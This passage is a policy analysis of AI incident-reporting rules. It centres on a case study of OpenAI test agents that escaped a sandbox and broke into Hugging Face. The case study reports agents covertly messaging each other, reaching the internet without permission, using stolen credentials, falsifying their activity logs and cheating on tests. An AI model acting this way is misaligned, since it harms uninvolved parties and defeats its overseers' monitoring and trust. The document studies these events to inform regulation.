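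Cost also depends on how many organisations a rule covers. Poireault (2026), in *US*, quotes a security company's estimate that about 316,000 would have to comply. CISA's 2024 proposal used a similar figure and estimated about 210,000 reports over eleven years, at a total cost of $2.6 billion to industry and government. The reports would average roughly 50 a day, far fewer than under the GDPR. CISA expected industry's largest expense to be the time organisations spent learning the rule. Narrowing the definition of an incident would save little of that time, since an organisation has to read the rule even if it never suffers an attack.

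The rule is also late. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The final text was not public in early October, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so outsiders could not tell whether CISA had narrowed the definition. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the review was still pending and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA.

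More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, an attack that shut down a regional power supply would still not be reportable under the law, although hardly anyone disputes that it should be. Congress could have made a short list of obvious cases reportable at once and left CISA to decide the doubtful ones. New York's AI law is closer to this approach. Legislators wrote the main categories of incident into the statute, and its new office can add detail later.

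Two features of CIRCIA would make broad reporting easier for companies to accept. A company can send a short first report and add to it later, and the government can't use the report itself as evidence in an enforcement action. According to Poireault's article, that protection doesn't cover the underlying incident or answers the government obtains by subpoena.

CIRCIA may also fill part of a gap in the AI laws. In the hypothetical attack on hospitals and a power supply, the AI developer has nothing to report, but the hospitals and the power company would probably have to report the attack once the rule is in force. However, they might not know that the attackers had used an AI model. Even if they did, CISA would hear about the attack from the victims and not from the AI developer, which could close the attackers' account.

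### Platforms and open-ended risks

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest comparison for the AI Act's broad duties, because it requires a small group of large companies to look for risks that legislators described only in general terms. Its Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The article sets no threshold for most of these effects and does not define "systemic". An outside auditor checks each company's compliance, and the company must publish its assessment and the audit report, though it can remove confidential material.

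A company can meet such a duty with a long document that contains little about its own service. In July 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that the shopping platform Temu's assessment of the risk from illegal products was inaccurate and relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission's own evidence from test purchases showed that shoppers were very likely to find unsafe or otherwise unlawful goods, including baby toys and small electronics.

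A regulator can check a shop's risk assessment by buying its toys. Checking an AI developer's estimate that its model adds little to the danger of a biological attack would be much harder, because such an attack may never have happened and the regulator would need expert testers and access to the model. Broad duties are therefore more likely to produce reports with little substance in AI, unless the regulator can run its own tests.

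In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It fined the social network X €120 million for the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, faults in its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to data. The decision did not depend on the meaning of systemic risk. The duties involved are more specific than the duty to assess risks, and a breach is easier to prove. One fine can't establish a pattern, but this one is what we would expect from legal theory.

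The Commission has also issued guidelines on elections, in 2024, and on the protection of children, in 2025. They give platforms much more detail about what to do but leave the legal definition as broad as before. Like the four named risks in the AI code of practice, such guidelines may lead companies to neglect subjects that aren't covered.

If a platform decides for itself how serious a risk to public debate is, an outside auditor can check whether it followed its own method and kept proper records. But without an agreed measure of seriousness, the auditor can hardly show that the platform's assessment was wrong. Illinois's AI auditors may face the same difficulty when a developer's framework relies on words like "acceptable".

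### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood the instructions for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning on to other airlines.

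NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report any event or condition that they think made flying less safe. This definition is very broad and sets no minimum amount of harm. NASA has received more than two million reports. Its analysts remove names before they add reports to a public database or warn the industry about a hazard.

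People report so much partly because reporting can protect them from penalties. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, though it can still record a violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Separate rules require airlines to notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents.

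Aviation combines a broad voluntary system for near misses with a narrower compulsory one for serious events. A pilot who isn't sure whether an event matters can report it, because the consequences of reporting are light. Under the GDPR, by contrast, both doubtful and serious cases go to a regulator that can fine the company.

Because the reports are voluntary, a rise from 50 reports about one runway to 100 may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that more pilots have heard about the problem. NASA can use the reports to find hazards but not to measure how common those hazards are. For the same reason, no one can say exactly how many crashes the reporting system has prevented.

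### With seven developers instead of thousands of companies

There is much less reason to fear a flood of reports for frontier AI than for data breaches. If seven developers each reported one incident a week, regulators would receive 364 reports a year, few enough for a small office to read them all. European data protection authorities receive more breach reports than that on an average day.

That changes if the definition counts individual harmful answers. If five developers' models each gave 100 such answers a day, the developers would together send 500 reports a day. The EU's wording on fundamental rights, read literally, could come close to this. A regulator could ask for a monthly total of minor events and a separate report of anything new or severe, much as the SEC's staff separated two kinds of filing.

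Anonymity, one of the main attractions of the aviation system, would be hard to preserve in AI reporting. Tens of thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but even an anonymous report that someone had stolen a leading model's weights would point to one of about seven companies. Reporters would have to rely more on legal protection. That protection is also riskier when the reporter is a company, because a developer might knowingly take a risk and then report it to avoid a penalty. Aviation's exclusions for deliberate violations and accidents suggest how to limit the protection.

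Aviation investigators also know from many crashes which near misses tend to come before disasters. AI regulators have no comparable history. If a model deceives its developer during ordinary use, the deception may be an early sign of something catastrophic or a fault that the developer can easily repair. This uncertainty makes it harder to write a precise list of near misses, but also gives regulators a reason to collect more reports of them.

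Narrow definitions also give regulators little information because catastrophes are rare. If a reportable disaster happens once in 30 years, a regulator that hears only about disasters will receive no reports in most years, whether companies are careful, careless or hiding events. If it also hears about near misses, and six developers report ten each in a year while a seventh reports none, it has a reason to question the seventh.

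## A test of the reporting definitions: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They hurt no one and the reported damage was limited, but they had escaped OpenAI's control and attacked a company that had no part in the test. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

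### What the models did

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it ran them without the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models worked in an isolated environment on 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that many copies of the models, working as agents, found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, played a smaller part. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found the shared messages and 700 joined the attack.

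| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, but the leaders responsible do not see its wider significance |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
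| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. Neither announcement gave a dollar figure for the damage.

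### The four categories applied

Only California's law was in force in July, but the answer would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the categories clearly do not apply.

The categories for stolen weights and for loss of control both require a death or bodily injury. "Loss of control" is the most natural description of what happened, but without a death or injury the incident falls outside that category. If the agents had also disabled a cooling system and an engineer had burned a hand repairing it, OpenAI would have had to report the escape, even though the burn would add almost no evidence about the danger.

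The intrusion does not qualify as a catastrophic risk that came true, because the harm was far below SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The cause does fit, since the law lists both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

The deception category doesn't require an injury, but the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this might be true, because the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might have just been using every available means to solve the problem, and the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence appeared in late August. According to Mission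 Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, not the company. Misleading Hugging Face wouldn't count, because the category covers only deception of the developer.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking of a particular target in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better. The exclusion makes sense for a test that invites a model to deceive its developer, since the developer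 then expects deception, but a developer testing some other ability has no such reason to expect it. Some of the earlier messages and internet access also occurred during training, so an exclusion for evaluations could hardly cover them.

Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, and that an intrusion with little financial harm falls far short of mass injury. An enforcer could respond by citing OpenAI, which in August called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level "that could allow for real loss of control". But if the models were just as dangerous in June, before anyone knew, it is unclear whether the July intrusion demonstrates an increase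 in risk or only reveals a danger that people had underestimated.

OpenAI had a duty to report only if all three conditions were met. If a lawyer gave each condition an even chance, and they were independent, the chance that OpenAI had this duty would be one in eight. The wording also discourages a company from reporting when it is unsure whether it has to. A company that files a GDPR breach notice admits only that something went wrong, whereas one that reports under the deception category comes close to admitting that its model has made a catastrophe more likely.

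### California's answer

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the quoted statements, neither of them said which condition was missing. Snow testified more than two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so he probably did not take the falsified logs into account.

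Others reached the same conclusion with varying confidence. Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) states without qualification that the incident would not have triggered reporting under any of the three state laws. Arnold and Llerena write that the answer is "arguably" no. The difference may come from how people summarise SB 53. The California State Assembly's briefing paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the law as requiring reports of incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. That summary omits the deception category, the only one under which it was debatable whether the incident had to be reported.

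Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to check, because a state that has received no reports can't tell whether companies had nothing to report or interpreted a doubtful case in their own favour.

### The same facts in Europe

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader, but it is also unclear whether the intrusion meets it. No one died or suffered serious harm to health. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and it repaired its systems, so the disruption was not irreversible. The cost of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials might amount to "serious harm to property", but the Act doesn't specify whether staff time and copied data count or how large the loss must be.

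The wording on fundamental rights is the most promising for an enforcer. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials and entered accounts on other services. If one of those accounts held a European's personal data, the intrusion may have led to an infringement of data protection law. An enforcer would still have to establish whose data the agents reached and which legal obligation was broken, because a break-in isn't automatically an infringement.

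It is also unclear whether the Act applied to the model that did most of the damage. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could rely on this exclusion because it never meant to release its research model. The European Commission could reply that the test stopped being a laboratory exercise once the agents reached the internet, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on the market. It could add that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use.

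The answer is much clearer under the code of practice, which adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches with a five-day deadline. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July, so a first report to the AI Office would have been due by 25 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it did not identify which ones.

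The Act's wording about rights and property is broad, but it still leaves several questions about the intrusion open. One specific line in the code covers the event almost exactly.

### Did the narrow definition fail?

The best argument that California's reporting definition failed is that a broader one could have alerted the state before the agents entered Hugging Face. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes incident reporting as a way for the state to track severe or high-risk events and deal with them promptly. About six weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If California had required reports of lost control even without an injury, and OpenAI had recognised what its team saw as such a loss, a report would have been due by mid-June, giving the state almost four weeks to ask questions before the intrusion.

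The length of the reporting deadline matters too. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents began running commands at Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, after the intrusion ended and one day before OpenAI told the public.

But under any legal definition, a company can report only what its staff have understood. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how extensively the agents had communicated, and OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs. They might not have filed a report under any definition. Even if they had, a small state office would have needed to understand it and respond within days. The dates show only that a wider definition could have led to a warning in time.

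One can also argue that the law worked as written. Legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, and this incident caused little. OpenAI disclosed its part within two days of detecting the suspicious activity, well before any 15-day deadline, and published a long account in August. A report under SB 53 would have contained far less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the contents of a report as the nature of the incident, its date and whether a frontier model was involved, and notes that reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outside researchers therefore learned more from OpenAI's announcement than they would have from a confidential report.

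In SB 53, the California Legislature also required the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have used that route, though the same four categories apply. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary covering April to June might have mentioned the agents' behaviour in May, but only if OpenAI had already assessed it as a catastrophic risk. The public would not have seen it, because late amendments to SB 53 made these summaries confidential (California State Assembly, 2025).

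Voluntary disclosure is weaker evidence for the law than it first appears. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it five days before OpenAI came forward, so the event would have been public anyway. A victim with poorer security might have noticed nothing. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another intrusion, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not previously disclosed it. But OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack did prompt Anthropic to review its own past tests, though no law required it to, and Anthropic found and published three similar intrusions.

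OpenAI limited the scope of the later investigation. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". OpenAI filled part of this gap in its own August account, where it admitted that some early signals should have led to a faster response. But a company is unlikely to be the most rigorous judge of its own delay, and Members of Congress who demanded records from OpenAI got little.

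If the definition was meant to give early warning, the view that it failed is therefore the stronger one. The facts that emerged in July and August were detailed and useful, but they came after the harm, and mostly because a victim noticed. The argument that the law worked as written is correct about the text, or at least about the state's reading of it, but it is a better defence of how officials applied the definition than of the definition itself.

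This one case is enough to prove that models can escape a frontier developer's control and attack another company without creating a clear duty to report. It can't show how often this happens. The German website and the incidents at Anthropic don't provide a reliable count either, because companies chose what to look for and, in most cases, what to publish. The case also can't show how many trivial reports a broader definition would produce. A regulator would need reports from several developers over a few years to estimate either number.

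### Wiener and the earlier bill

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, became more critical of the compromise over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September, Mission Local reported that he thought abandoning SB 1047 had been a mistake. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener said, because an incident could become reportable under that bill in several ways.

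He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting by itself or a failure of controls even without an injury. But the incident would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which is close to the condition in SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena judged hardest to satisfy. OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument under SB 1047, but with one difficult condition to rely on instead of three.

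Calvin thinks SB 1047's other duties, including yearly audits and measures against loss of control, would have mattered more. That is plausible, since an auditor might have asked why OpenAI ran powerful models with fewer safeguards than its public products had. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that his first bill was the right one, but the bill's text largely supports his view.

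### Proposals to change what companies report

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its definition of these incidents, quoted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), covers conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

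This wording fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely, perhaps too closely to cover other incidents. It would not cover the agents' earlier escape onto the internet, because they had not yet broken into anyone else's systems. It would also not cover agents breaking further into OpenAI's own research network in the week after the intrusion, because OpenAI is not a third party. And if agents took over a public website that held no confidential information, the developer could argue that the definition did not apply.

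OpenAI's request for monitoring is more valuable than the definition that comes with it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate about its own system, with hindsight, but it suggests that a duty to monitor models might prevent harm that a duty to report would only record. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who heads an AI control systems company, warned that such duties could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. California could reduce that risk by applying the monitoring duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it does with safety frameworks.

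Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition much further but make most reports less demanding. Companies would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields like biology or hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. They would report loss of control and model theft even when no injury resulted. The narrow categories in current laws would still apply to more demanding disclosures. To limit the burden, companies could report many events periodically, or send a short notice first and the details after dealing with the problem.

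| Definition | Agents reach the internet but enter no other company's systems | Agents enter Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Reportable only if the deception category applies | Disputed; the state's answer is no |
| SB 1047 | Probably reportable, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Probably reportable, on the same condition |
| OpenAI's proposed wording | Not covered | Covered |
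| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Reportable | Reportable |

The word "unexpected" in Arnold and Llerena's proposal could require developers to report too many events. They cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer runs 10,000 test tasks a week and models cheat unexpectedly on 1% of them, it would have 100 events to report every week. Reporting periodic totals would make that manageable, but a quarterly total for April to June would have reached the state in July at the earliest, perhaps too late to help Hugging Face. An escape from an isolated test environment is rare and serious enough to justify an immediate notice, even if the details come later.

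*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice of how far a risk must have materialised to be reportable as separate from the choice of whether to make reporting compulsory. A legislature could therefore make near misses reportable without attaching the same penalties to them as to disasters. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would partly do this. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill has four independent triggers for a report, three of which require no harm, and a 72-hour deadline.

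California's emergency office cannot make such a change. The California Legislature let it designate, by regulation, federal reporting rules that are at least about as strict as the state's, but not add new categories of incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies a narrow power to refine what companies must report, so that the list can change as officials learn which events matter. They would also give agencies investigative powers, because no form can cover every question. After the July intrusion, for instance, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the instructions had pushed the models towards extreme measures. New York's office can already write rules and could test this approach from January 2027.

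More reports would require more triage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls on the state to ensure that it receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". That has to come first, because triage is of little use to an office that receives no reports. The report's advice may have some influence in Sacramento, since one contributor, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

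On 7 December, California legislators introduced bills that would make companies report more often, even when nothing has gone wrong. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The emergency office could limit research or delay the internal use of new models if progress threatened security or developers' control. The same outlet's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that outsiders would verify the monthly reports and that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over the loss of control and its slow disclosure, supports the bill.

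Senator Jerry McNerney's bills would temporarily pause work on AI that improves itself and require outside evaluators to oversee development continuously. The package also aims for safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Outside evaluators could have caught the agents' messages in May without anyone at OpenAI having to decide that they were an incident. But neither outlet mentions a change to SB 53's four categories. If those stay the same, the next developer whose models escape without hurting anyone can make the same arguments about deception and catastrophic risk.

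## Alleged violations, investigations and lawsuits

No court has yet decided whether a developer broke a frontier AI law. Enforcement so far consists of allegations, inquiries and unfinished lawsuits. Most of the lawsuits rely on general laws that do not mention AI. The table lists disputes in order from the narrowest law to the broadest, and ends with a developer's challenge to a statute.

| Dispute | Law relied on | Latest known stage |
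|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI, February and September 2026 | SB 53 | Alleged; no announced penalty case |
| European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Act | Information requests and planned investigations, according to press reports |
| Florida v. OpenAI, June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud | Undecided |
| Eight other states v. OpenAI, October 2026 | Consumer protection | Undecided |
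| Four nonprofits v. five developers, November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law | Undecided |
| California v. OpenAI, November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Undecided |
| xAI v. Bonta, December 2025 | US Constitution, against California's training data law | Court refused to suspend the law; xAI appealed |

### Claims under SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so an alleged violation may depend more on the wording of that framework than on the wording of the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had not yet published its separate framework for regulators, so the accusation concerned the Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

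GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that framework's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model, where, according to Fortune, it wrote that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model that is very good at hacking but can't work alone for long would therefore need the safeguards under the Midas Project's reading but not under OpenAI's.

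OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading, since it wrote the framework before SB 53 existed and had no legal reason to be precise. But a safety report is probably the wrong place to settle what the framework meant. SB 53 already lets a developer change its framework openly, with a published justification. If a company can instead explain what an old promise meant when it releases a model that might break it, the promise does little to constrain the company. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally may not help an enforcer much, because it applies to the statute and not to OpenAI's framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

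The allegations of September 2026 are easier to check. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each area. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI gave no tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are," but that they then have to follow those rules.

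OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It added that its framework for regulators explains how the practices in its Preparedness Framework "align with specific regulatory requirements". This suggests OpenAI regards the newer document as a guide to existing practice rather than a source of new duties. That defence is weak if OpenAI promised tiers in the document, because SB 53 penalises large developers for not following what they published.

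Some of the missing tiers are more serious than others. OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework and rated it "critical", the highest level, so the missing cyber tier looks mostly like a labelling failure. OpenAI could not have assigned a tier for manipulation because it had left that part of its framework blank. The missing loss-of-control tier is the most serious because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, according to the Midas Project, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. OpenAI might have assigned tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

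Even if the Midas Project is right, any fine for OpenAI would be small. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so fines for three releases would total at most $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers per release counts separately.

Neither set of allegations had led to an announced penalty case by early December. The allegations do not involve SB 53's size thresholds, and a broader definition of catastrophic risk would not have made OpenAI's promises clearer.

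### The European inquiries

The European Commission can rely on a much broader definition of harm, but it may first face a dispute over which activities the AI Act covers. Euronews reported that the EU's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would not be a finding that either company broke the law.

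Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption protects this kind of testing, as The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. The exemption depends on when an incident happens, not on how much harm it does. A developer could invoke it if an unreleased model disabled a hospital during a test, but not if a public chatbot leaked one customer's address.

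The Commission could reply that the agents' escape turned the exercise into testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover. But the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. An accidental escape fits this definition poorly, since the developer meant the test to stay inside the simulation. The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, whose duty to assess risks from a model's development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. This argument is strongest for models already on the market, because Article 55 clearly applies to their providers.

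Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider of general-purpose models for ignoring a request for information or giving incomplete or misleading answers. This power depends less on the meaning of harm. A company could argue that the Commission has no right to ask about exempt research, but refusing on that ground would be risky.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it builds into its public products. The main example is the Hugging Face intrusion. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it strictly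 controlled such tests, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

The complaint covers much more than one intrusion. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the figures are right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents, which weakens the argument that companies will publish what SB 53 doesn't require them to report. However, the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, and OpenAI may have published the worst ones.

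OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri disputed the choice of defendant more than the facts. The parties may still disagree about when OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, however, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 and 20 July.

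The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and Bonta uses all three words. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out the claims:

- **Unlawful:** OpenAI created a public nuisance, because its models obstructed the free use of property and its unsafe practices put people and businesses with internet-connected devices at risk.
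- **Unfair:** OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the danger.
- **Fraudulent:** OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, and its agents entered other companies' systems by impersonation and with stolen or falsified credentials.

The claim about the agents' own deception is the most unusual. A court would have to treat an agent's use of a stolen password as a fraudulent business practice of OpenAI, even if no one at the company told it to steal. Under SB 53's reporting duty, by contrast, a model's deception counts only if it deceives the developer. The claim about OpenAI's public statements is much more conventional, because a judge can compare what the company announced with what its staff knew.

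Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, end the nuisance, repay money it gained unfairly and surrender profits. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI can't predict its exposure from that figure, because the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted a violation by both defendants for each of 500,000 customers who saw a misleading statement, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

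The suit does not appear to include a claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code, and Vinyas lists no SB 53 claim. A claim that OpenAI should have reported the Hugging Face intrusion would have contradicted the state's own emergency office, which had already told legislators that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion.

Some of Bonta's other allegations look like violations of SB 53, which forbids large developers to break their own frameworks or to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the frameworks. Bonta may have left out SB 53 claims because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and promises about a secure test environment may not be statements about either. SB 53 also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good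 faith. He may also have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because it lets a court order a company to change how it works, which seems to be what he wants most, while SB 53 provides for penalties. Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", a much broader duty than any in SB 53.

A court order may come too late to affect the models in question. In a reply to Vinyas, Garrett Baker doubted that the case would move fast enough unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues.

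### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

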